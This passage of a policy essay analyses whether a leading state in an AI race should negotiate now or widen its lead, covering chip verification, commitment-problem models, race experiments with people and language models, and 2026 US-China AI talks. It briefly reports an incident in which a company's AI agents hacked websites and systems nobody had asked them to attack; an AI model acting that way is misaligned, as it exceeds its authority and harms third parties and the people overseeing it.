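Emery-Xu and colleagues take what states know about each other's capabilities as given and don't model the decision to reveal them. In practice, a rival may take silence as a sign that the lead is small. It may also doubt a claim to be ahead, since a state that is behind has reason to bluff, as Khrushchev did. A demonstration is more convincing than a statement, but it may show the rival what is possible.

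Under an agreement, each side's restraint depends on the other being able to check it, but such checks may also expose how capable each side is. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes a proposed US-China pause in which both countries declare their computing power, allow inspectors to count chips and audit data centres, and make their research transparent. Gan also cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to verify a deal can threaten a state's security. If such a pause broke down between near-equals, they would resume racing knowing precisely how close they were.

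### What could inspectors see in 2026?

Arms inspectors have sometimes found ways to learn one fact without learning much else. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, they measured the neutrons that warheads gave off to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable measurement can detect what harm an AI system might do.

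Chips are easier to check than capabilities. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the task into watching declared facilities, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They think the first two are feasible today if governments are willing to impose strict controls. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and only three make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. As a last resort, inspectors can cut the power to a declared facility.

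Finding hidden chips is harder. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It has matched only 15 percent of the total to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites. As developers learn to do more with less computing power, smaller sites will start to matter.

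Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that many of the ideal technical tools don't exist yet, but that physical access to data centres can often replace them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as usable now, though they are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, expect that within about a year governments could check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what.

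Researchers are also trying to reduce how much each side has to trust the other's equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a computing cluster, which would provide evidence of how the owner used it. Someone would still have to work out from that evidence whether the owner broke the rules.

Verification in 2026 could therefore detect a large, prohibited training run much more reliably than it could reveal the quality of a rival's best model or its researchers' latest ideas. That suits a leader that wants to prove its restraint without disclosing its exact position, but it also means a rival could make progress that counting chips would not detect.

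The faster a cheat can catch up, the sooner inspectors have to detect the cheating. In Gan's example, a laggard six months behind would need 12 months to reach a leader that had paused. But computing power doubles every six months even during the pause, so after two years the laggard would need only 5.7 months. The states would have to spend more and more on monitoring to deter cheating, and after 18.9 months it would cost more than the pause was worth. The pause could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but the two states would have no reason to begin if it cost twice as much.

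## Should a leader negotiate now or widen its lead first?

A leader that wants an agreement can open talks now, or it can spend a year or two pulling further ahead and then negotiate from a stronger position. Writers who think superintelligence could be disastrous disagree about which is safer.

### The case for widening the lead

Aschenbrenner argued for widening the lead in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought a lead would buy time for safety and prevent a close race. If AI speeds up AI research, a state that is a few months ahead could soon have an overwhelming advantage. Two nearly level states would then have strong reasons to cut corners, steal each other's work or attack before the other finished. He also expected a treaty between them to fail, because a state that secretly broke it could be too far ahead to catch before its rival responded. He wanted the United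 States to get clearly ahead first. As Rendall and colleagues describe his plan, Washington would then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength.

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

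Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026) reports that Amodei wants American companies to slow down only as much as their lead allows, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed any further. He therefore makes protecting the lead a condition of slowing down. In November, he again called for coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

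This position depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns that AI will soon be powerful enough to let governments repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale. Aschenbrenner feared totalitarian rule that might never end. If they are right, enmity (η) is close to 1 in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, a leader facing a mortal enemy can spend no more time on safety than the length of its lead.

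### The case for negotiating now

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman warn that rivals might go to war to stop a state from building superintelligence, and a wider lead brings that risk closer. They also see a threat to liberal democracy, because whoever controlled superintelligence in the winning country could dominate its citizens as well as its enemies.

Rendall and colleagues question whether Aschenbrenner's plan could work. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then intimidate or disarm a nuclear power without unacceptable consequences. It would also have to care enough about safety to use its lead for that purpose, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration.

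They don't think a preventive war is certain, or even easy to imagine. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear power's data centres would be extremely dangerous. Still, the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take that risk again if its rival's AI was visibly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could turn such a crisis into a war. Because AI is harder to count than missiles, each side might also overestimate its chances in a confrontation.

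Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead. So he would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as he could without losing.

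### How long is the American lead?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* collects several estimates, which measure different things. The last row of the table comes from a January 2026 essay by Amodei, quoted in SiliconANGLE (2026).

| What the estimate measures | American lead |
|---|---|
| Release dates of comparable models (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |
| The same, plus an allowance for unreleased models (ChinaTalk) | About 9 months |
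| What the difference in computing power should produce (Institute for Progress) | About 13 months |
| The same, after Chinese companies copy American models (Institute for Progress) | About 6.5 months |
| Ability to make the most advanced chips in quantity (Amodei) | Several years |

Release dates are the most direct evidence of the size of the American lead, but they don't account for models that companies haven't released. American companies often hold back their strongest models for months, while ChinaTalk cites evidence that Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, instead starts from the computing power available to top laboratories, which is about 16 times greater in the United States than in China. It then estimates, on thin evidence, that distillation erases half of the resulting lead.

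All the estimates of the lead in models are shorter than the year or two that Amodei would like for safety work, except perhaps the one that ignores copying. His concrete proposals would use up less of the lead. One is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The United States could keep its lead through a delay of that length even if China didn't slow down at all, but not through the many years of delay that Lifland thinks are necessary.

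ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down without an agreement and still stay ahead, because Chinese companies depend on American progress. It compares them to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Chinese companies copy American models, use techniques that American companies have already tested, and buy training data more cheaply a few months later. If American companies held their models back for another six months, Chinese companies would have older models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

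This is a good reason to doubt that every month of American delay would shorten the lead by a month. But holding a model back from the public doesn't make it safer for the company using it internally. Slowing the research itself would reduce that danger, and ChinaTalk accepts that this would shorten the lead somewhat.

### What chip controls do to the lead

The Institute for Progress's figures suggest how much chip controls could matter. If a 16-to-1 lead in computing power gives the United States a 13-month lead in AI, and every doubling counts equally, each doubling adds a little over three months. If relaxed controls let Chinese laboratories double their computing power, the American lead would therefore shrink by about three months, not counting any Chinese gains from copying. By the same reasoning, American laboratories could give up half their computing power and lose only about three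 months.

Controls do more for the lead if the United States also stops companies from copying its models. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests its safeguards have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. But customers can still see the code a model writes and the steps it takes, which are valuable for training other models to write software. Anthropic also expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards.

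China has narrowed the gap despite the controls, and NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* explains why Washington has trouble tightening them. Smugglers move chips through Southeast Asia, and Chinese companies rent American chips in data centres there. China can retaliate by restricting rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones, and American data centres rely on Chinese components. The Trump administration has also been willing to sell China some fairly advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200, though Beijing has avoided them to build up its own industry. To restrict the rentals, the United States began in November 2026 to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

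Supporters of controls often describe the American advantage as temporary. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) says democracies have a "narrow window" in which to pull ahead. In January, Amodei expected the critical period for building powerful AI to fall within the few years before China could make enough advanced chips of its own. If he is right, a temporary advantage might be enough. But if the window closes before anyone builds superintelligence, Washington will have less bargaining power than it has now, which is a reason to negotiate early.

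Controls can also give the leader something to trade, but only if it is willing to relax them. Amodei would keep them whatever China agreed to on safety, so his plan gives up that leverage. Beijing also sees the controls as a reason for distrust. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* reported that, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, a top Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. According to The Straits Times, the *Global Times* added that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI, because countries would have to learn more by trial and error.

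### Why a growing lead weakens the leader's promises

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A declining state can't trust a rising one to keep its promises, so it may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that bargaining breaks down in this way when large shifts in power happen quickly.

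An invented example applies this to an AI lead. Two states divide a benefit worth 1 this year and another worth 4 next year, when AI is more powerful. In either year, the laggard can reject the leader's offer and start a confrontation, such as a blockade or an attack on data centres. The winner takes whatever benefits remain, and the confrontation does damage worth 0.5 to each state. The leader has a 60 percent chance of winning a confrontation this year.

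If the laggard starts a confrontation now, it expects 40 percent of 5, minus 0.5, or 1.5. It will accept a deal only if it expects at least that much over the two years. The leader can't commit in advance, so next year it will offer the laggard only what the laggard could get from a confrontation then.

| Leader's chance of winning next year | Leader's share next year | Laggard's share next year | What the laggard needs this year |
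|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.9 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 3.7 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 0 | 1.5 |

A growing lead gives the leader a larger share next year, so the laggard demands more this year in compensation. The leader has only 1 to give this year, so no deal is possible in the last two rows. The laggard starts a confrontation and the leader gets 2.5, although it would have got 3.5 from a deal. In the last row, both states would do better if the leader could hand over everything this year and 1 next year, which would give the leader 3 and the laggard 2. The laggard would reject that offer because it couldn't make the leader hand over next year's share.

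Let p₁ and p₂ be the leader's chances this year and next, and V the value of next year's benefit. As long as the laggard could still gain something by fighting next year, a deal is possible if

V · (p₂ − p₁) ≤ p₁.

The left side is what the laggard loses next year because the leader has become stronger. The right side is the share of this year's benefit that the leader could expect to win in a confrontation, which is also the most it can give up as compensation. With V at 4 and p₁ at 60 percent, the deal fails once p₂ exceeds 75 percent. The more valuable future AI is compared with today's, the smaller the increase in the lead needed to make a deal impossible.

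This supports negotiating before the lead grows, but a leader can safely pull ahead of a rival that has no good way to stop it. If the laggard would lose 1 instead of 0.5 in a confrontation, it can expect only 1 from fighting now. The leader can concede that much this year, so a deal is possible however large the lead becomes.

The commitment problem is reversed if China is catching up. Suppose the leader's chance of winning a confrontation will fall from 60 percent to 45, and the laggard will make the offers. The leader could then count on at most 1 this year and 1.3 next year, together less than the 2.5 it expects from a confrontation now. Washington would have reason to distrust China's promises and might be tempted to act before it lost its advantage.

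### Does it matter who gains more?

A government may refuse a deal that benefits it because the deal would benefit its rival more. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states usually care about such relative gains, since today's partner could be tomorrow's enemy. He expressed this in a formula. If a is a state's own gain, b its partner's gain and k its sensitivity to the difference, the deal is worth

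a − k · (b − a).

Suppose sharing technology would gain the leader 2 and the laggard 5. The leader refuses if k, the weight a state puts on the gap between the two gains, is above 0.67. If the leader would gain 5 and the laggard 2, the laggard refuses above the same value of k. Both sides accept a deal that gives each of them 2, whatever the value of k. A government that worries about relative gains should therefore find it easier to cooperate on preventing a shared disaster than on dividing the benefits of AI.

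Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that relative gains matter much less when there are many states, because a state that rejects a good deal with one partner falls behind all the others that accept such deals. His argument applies less to the United States and China, which are well ahead of everyone else in AI. Powell argued the same year that relative gains matter when a state could use them to attack or coerce its partner, and that cooperation becomes easier when war is too destructive to be a realistic option.

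By Powell's argument, the dispute over AI is about military power. Fearon doubts that AI would let one nuclear power disarm another. Jeffrey Ding's research on electricity gives another reason for doubt. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* reports that electrification took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics, so a lead of months in a similar technology might make little military difference. Ding accepts that AI could be different if it speeds up its own development. A leader that expects slow military effects has less reason to worry about letting China gain more from a deal.

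### How the threat of sabotage changes the choice

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a rival wouldn't have to start a war to stop a leader. It could spy on the leader's AI projects, secretly disrupt the training of a model, launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the building. If each state can sabotage the other's attempt to dominate, neither has much to gain by trying. The paper called this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

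In the earlier example, sabotage that takes few resources has much the same effect as confrontation that does little damage. It gives the laggard a reason to act before the lead grows, so the leader has to weigh the chance of retaliation. Suppose the leader can sign a deal now that keeps its lead constant and is worth 3.5 to it. If it widens its lead instead, it gets everything, worth 5, if the laggard does nothing, but only 2.5 if the laggard confronts it.

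With these numbers, widening the lead is better as long as the chance of a confrontation is below 60 percent. But if a confrontation could lead to nuclear war and the leader therefore values confrontation at −20, that threshold falls to 6 percent. If widening the lead also carried a 15 percent risk of an accident that would be disastrous for both sides, valued at −5, it would be no better than the deal even if the laggard never retaliated.

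Sabotage deters a leader only if the laggard can see when the leader is close to success. A missile launch is obvious, but an AI breakthrough might be a new training method that nobody outside the company knows about. The laggard could attack too late, or attack a harmless project by mistake. The damage also has to last, and a company can keep copies of a model in several places, so an attack on one data centre might delay it for only a few weeks. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and a threat to bomb a nuclear-armed state's data centres is hard to believe.

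Deterrence might also weaken as the lead grows, because better AI could help the leader defend its computers. A laggard that expects this has a reason to sabotage the leader early. Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed that states make the standoff more stable by telling rivals in advance which projects would provoke an attack, and by building data centres far from cities. Telling rivals in advance requires some communication between the two governments, even if they never sign a treaty.

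### Giving each side a hold over the other

In *AI 2040* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, recommends turning sabotage into part of an agreement. In its scenario, Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, make all AI research public and allow dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the frontier.

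Each country would also give the other the power to destroy its AI computers. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes an arrangement in which the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. China would put its data centres in Canada, and its chips would need messages from the United States. If either country broke the deal, the other could stop the messages and destroy the data centres without attacking its rival's territory.

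In the two-year example, the laggard distrusts the leader's promises because it will have no power to punish the leader for breaking them next year. Plan A addresses this commitment problem by letting the laggard keep that power. In Stafford and Trager's deal, the leader shares technology, and the laggard can punish a broken promise by racing again.

The two governments would first have to find each other's chips. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, about 99 percent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, and the equipment for checking them would add at most about 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the United States could become confident that it had accounted for at least 98.5 percent of China's chips. But some of the monitoring technology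 would take one or two years to develop, so if the American lead is seven to nine months, Washington would have to start work on it before it needs a deal.

Forethought worries most that the deal could collapse. Both countries would keep building data centres during the slowdown, and these computers are the "dry tinder" in the paper's title. If the race restarted, AI could improve far faster than it would have without the deal. Mutual destruction of the extra computers is supposed to prevent this, but each government would have to carry out the threat in a crisis. A false alarm could also destroy most of a country's AI industry.

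The plan also faces the problem of relative gains. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that it would attract China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, the terms Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing would see terms that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders put aside politics and greed.

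Friedman's objection is strong if Washington believes it can keep its lead and use it safely. It is weaker if Washington expects to lose the lead anyway, or agrees with Lifland that no likely lead would be long enough, because the United States would then give up much less by making the concession.

### What evidence would favour each side?

The most useful evidence would show how long it takes to make advanced AI safe. A modest lead would be very valuable if an extra year of work produced reliable methods for controlling systems that improve themselves. But if researchers still could not tell whether a system was safe after several years of progress, widening the lead from 7 months to 13 would not solve the problem.

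The recent restrictions on distillation will also test how far the lead can grow. If the gap in release dates widens towards 13 months over the next year or so, it will mean that Chinese companies had been relying heavily on American models, and the United States would lose less by slowing down alone. If the gap stays at about seven months, China is either getting around the restrictions or making more progress of its own than the Institute for Progress assumes. Either explanation would favour negotiating while the United States is still ahead.

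The danger of Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on how China responds to a widening gap. New limits on rare earth exports, attempts to sabotage American laboratories or military pressure on Taiwan would suggest that Beijing won't wait passively while its position worsens. If China accepted tighter controls and kept talking about safety, the plan would look less dangerous.

Some preparations make sense under either strategy. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend extending the American lead to gain time and bargaining power, while developing verification technology and keeping international cooperation possible. But extending the lead through tighter chip controls may make China less willing to talk. Verification research doesn't have that drawback, and it would shorten the wait for an agreement once the leader wanted one.

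## Do people and governments behave as the models predict?

Knowing how real leaders and laggards behave would help a leader decide whether to negotiate or pull further ahead, but there is little direct evidence. Researchers have tested people and language models in a laboratory version of an AI race, and others have watched people play governments and companies in war games. The United States and China also made several agreements about AI in 2026, which show what two rivals will accept in practice.

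### Near prizes and distant prizes

The laboratory race comes from an evolutionary model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Players in the model follow simple rules instead of calculating their best strategy. They tend to copy others who are doing better, so successful rules spread.

Two players race towards a prize over a series of development rounds, earning some income in each. In every round, they each choose to develop safely or unsafely. Unsafe development is faster and saves the cost of precautions, but it can cause a setback that wipes out everything the player has earned. Han and colleagues compare three rules: always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safely and then copy the rival's previous move. The copying rule is a form of reciprocity, because a player who follows it rewards a careful rival and punishes a reckless one.

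If the prize is near, it is worth far more than the income from the rounds, so almost everything depends on finishing first. Let v be how many times faster unsafe development is, and R the chance that a player who is always unsafe suffers a setback. Two safe players do better than two unsafe ones if

R > 1 − 1/v,

but safe behaviour spreads only if

R > 1 − 1/(3v).

The 3 appears because unsafe players win more of the prize. An unsafe player wins the whole prize against a safe opponent, where a safe player would win half, and wins half against an unsafe opponent, where a safe player would win nothing.

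When v is 1.5, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between these thresholds, players become reckless even though all of them would do better if everyone were safe. Reciprocity doesn't help, because a player who is safe for even one round against an unsafe rival falls behind and can't catch up by copying the rival. The thresholds stay the same if a setback harms both players.

If the prize is distant, the income from each round matters more than the prize and one bad round does little harm, so a player can keep its rival from exploiting it by copying the rival's moves. In the main example of Han and colleagues, if nobody monitors safety, the payoffs imply that players who are always safe can hold out against unsafe ones only when R is above 64 percent. For players who copy, the threshold is 25 percent. Part of that advantage comes from the generous assumption that a player who copies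 an unsafe rival bears no risk of a setback. If it bore the same risk as the rival, the threshold would be 50 percent.

Abraham and colleagues also found that restraint is harder to sustain when AGI is close, although their players calculate what to do, while those in Han and colleagues' model only imitate others. Both players in Han and colleagues' model start level, so it doesn't predict what a state with an initial lead would do.

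### What people did in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online to play a version of this game. Each participant ran a company and competed against one other participant. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round, so it averaged nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them.

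Each player also earned points in every round:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player is safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player is unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had acted unsafely, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The rules strongly reward being slightly more reckless than the rival. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and the race lasts nine rounds. If both players are always safe, each gets 59 points. A player who makes a single unsafe choice against a safe rival wins the whole prize with only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and so can expect 99 points. The same temptation drives the ratchet in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

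Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose the safe option more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people who disliked risk would choose it more often than others. The data supported neither prediction. When they explored the data further, they found that players mainly reacted to each other. If a player had just chosen the safe option in a level race, the odds that their next choice would be unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just made an unsafe choice.

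A player's position mattered too, but less clearly. When both players had just been safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of making an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but when a player had just been unsafe against a safe rival, each step raised those odds by about a fifth. The reduction is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round.

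Players who fell behind may have been unsafe to earn extra points rather than because they feared losing. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could earn an extra 1.4 points per round by being unsafe, at no risk. In a real AI race, however, a competitor that fell behind might cause a disaster even if it lost.

The experiment provides some support for the idea that laggards take more risks, which appears in the models of both Armstrong and colleagues and Stafford and colleagues, but it can't show which model is better. No player started with a lead, and most of those who got ahead did so by being unsafe, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the lead. The players also couldn't negotiate. The prize was always near and worth about 11 points per round, far more than a player could earn in a round, so the experiment doesn't test whether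 reciprocity works better when the prize is distant.

### What language models did in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, had seven language models each play the same game against copies of itself. In the first five rounds, people made unsafe choices 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and 73 to 83 percent for the three Gemini models.

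For five of the models, Pham and colleagues give the share of unsafe choices over the whole race at each level of maximum risk. The second column shows what an evolutionary model of this game predicts if players readily copy successful rules.

| Maximum risk | Evolutionary prediction | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
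| 10% | 99.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.8% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

Neither these models nor people switched sharply from unsafe to safe between 60 and 90 percent. Domingos and Han could make the evolutionary model resemble human behaviour only by adding so much randomness that players barely favoured the rules that scored best. The model is therefore a weak guide to what a particular government would do.

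Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option in almost every round when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. Its overall average implies that it also nearly always chose the safe option at 60 percent. These choices give the two players the highest combined payoff at every risk level. But a model playing against a copy of itself has an opponent that is likely to reason the same way, and a government can't expect that of its rival.

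Only two models played in larger races, with three to five competitors. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano's rate barely changed with position, from 84 percent when leading to 87 percent when last.

Changing the instructions had a much bigger effect. When Pham and colleagues told models that the company's executive was very willing to take risks, the share of unsafe choices was 50 to 98 percentage points higher than when they described the executive as very cautious. With the most risk-tolerant executives, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices more often when leading than when last. This is probably because players who take more risks are more likely to get ahead. The same pattern could affect the human results, which is a reason for caution about them.

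The models may not have understood the game either. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. They didn't run this test on the seven main models. The study is therefore poor evidence about how governments behave, though it does show how much the results depend on which model plays and on its instructions.

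### What happens in war games

War games let players bargain, spy, threaten and break promises, rather than just choose between two options. In the 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, players repeatedly reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. The facilitators came to see cooperation between states as crucial to avoiding catastrophe, and the security of AI companies' computers as crucial to how the race went.

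The losing bloc's frequent use of force fits the commitment problem well, and better than it fits models in which a state that is far behind gives up without fighting.

But these findings come from facilitators' recollections of games run over four years. Nobody ran otherwise identical games with small and large leads to test whether the size of the lead affected the leader's willingness to cooperate. Players also know that a war in the game will kill nobody, which may make them more willing to start one. And the game's designers had to decide in advance how AI would develop and what each action could achieve.

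### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November, and each meeting produced a small step on AI.

| Meeting | What they agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | To hold a new round of talks on AI safety | Almost all the details |
| Washington, September | To set up a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Which incidents to report, and what to tell the other side |
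| Shenzhen, November | To keep humans involved in major military decisions, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent | Which decisions count as major, and how anyone would check |

In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reported in July that the American and Chinese governments had announced few details of the talks they agreed to in May. Officials in both countries had become more worried about AI since April, when Anthropic released its Mythos model, which had unprecedented abilities in cyberattacks. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, said talks would also help the United States learn about China's progress and vulnerabilities. A government can therefore join talks to gather intelligence, whether or not it favors restraint.

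Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, held the first dialogue in September, just before the Washington summit. According to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, Bessent wanted the two sides to agree on the main dangers, such as AI agents that nobody can control and hackers who don't work for any government. The summit also produced a plan to improve crisis communication between the two armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that the governments hadn't made clear how serious an incident must be before they use the new channel.

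One possible use is in a repeat of the OpenAI incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the company's agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. A similar break-in at a Chinese power station could look deliberate.

Even so, progress was slow. In mid-November, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the channel wasn't yet working and that the two sides still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. In October, the Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian had published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which said the next dialogue needed to settle much firmer commitments than a telephone line: a shared definition of serious risk, and rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a side that fails to report one.

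The governments scheduled that dialogue for November 27, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether the meeting took place. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), wanted the talks to move on to what developers must do before releasing a system.

The military agreement came out of the Shenzhen summit on November 19. The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This would go further than the two countries' 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

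No written statement from the summit mentions the agreement, according to VOA. China's version is also vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes Xi's call to keep AI under human control, but Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account doesn't mention limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

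The agreement to keep humans involved in decisions could slow both sides down if they kept it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster than their enemies can. But a commander who approves every AI recommendation is still involved in the decision, so each side could claim to comply without slowing down.

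### What they refused to give up

Neither government accepted a slowdown in AI development itself. The Trump administration explicitly rejected the industry's calls for one, according to Guancha's *美财长贝森特：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026). Bessent said in September that AI companies "can slow down anytime they want to". In Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" and opposed anything that would "control or stifle" it. Chinese state newspapers had already dismissed the American companies' proposals, although that is weaker evidence of Beijing's position than a formal refusal.

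Both governments also tried to keep technology from each other. Days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its chip controls and signed a declaration with nine partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and India. VOA reports that the partners promised to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. China's foreign ministry replied that it opposed closed and exclusive groups.

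China had proposed its own export controls on October 16. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese AI through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

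These controls don't fit well with models that assume only the leader has anything worth sharing. China may be behind overall but still have methods that American companies would like to copy. It may also want something to bargain with, as it has had with rare earths.

### Which models fit this record?

A leading state gives up very little by agreeing to an incident channel, so nearly every model allows for one. George Chen of The Asia Group, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, suggests that governments may prefer to begin with easy subjects such as farm trade, because early results build trust for harder ones. If he is right, the small steps of 2026 could lead to larger ones. But if the two governments agreed to those steps only because they required little sacrifice, cooperation will stop when further steps require more.

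The refusal of the United States and China to slow down is consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, a trust dilemma or a deadlock, though Trump's remarks in Shenzhen fit a deadlock best. It also fits Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model if China is still catching up and the United States thinks its lead is too large, or the danger too small, for waiting to be worthwhile.

The governments would behave much the same in public in all four cases. The cases differ in what each government would do if it trusted the other, or in how much it fears a disaster, and readers can't infer either from a summit statement.

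The lack of a deal trading technology for restraint is just as ambiguous, because either side might refuse one in Stafford and Trager's model. The United States has offered no such deal, so nobody knows whether China would have accepted it.

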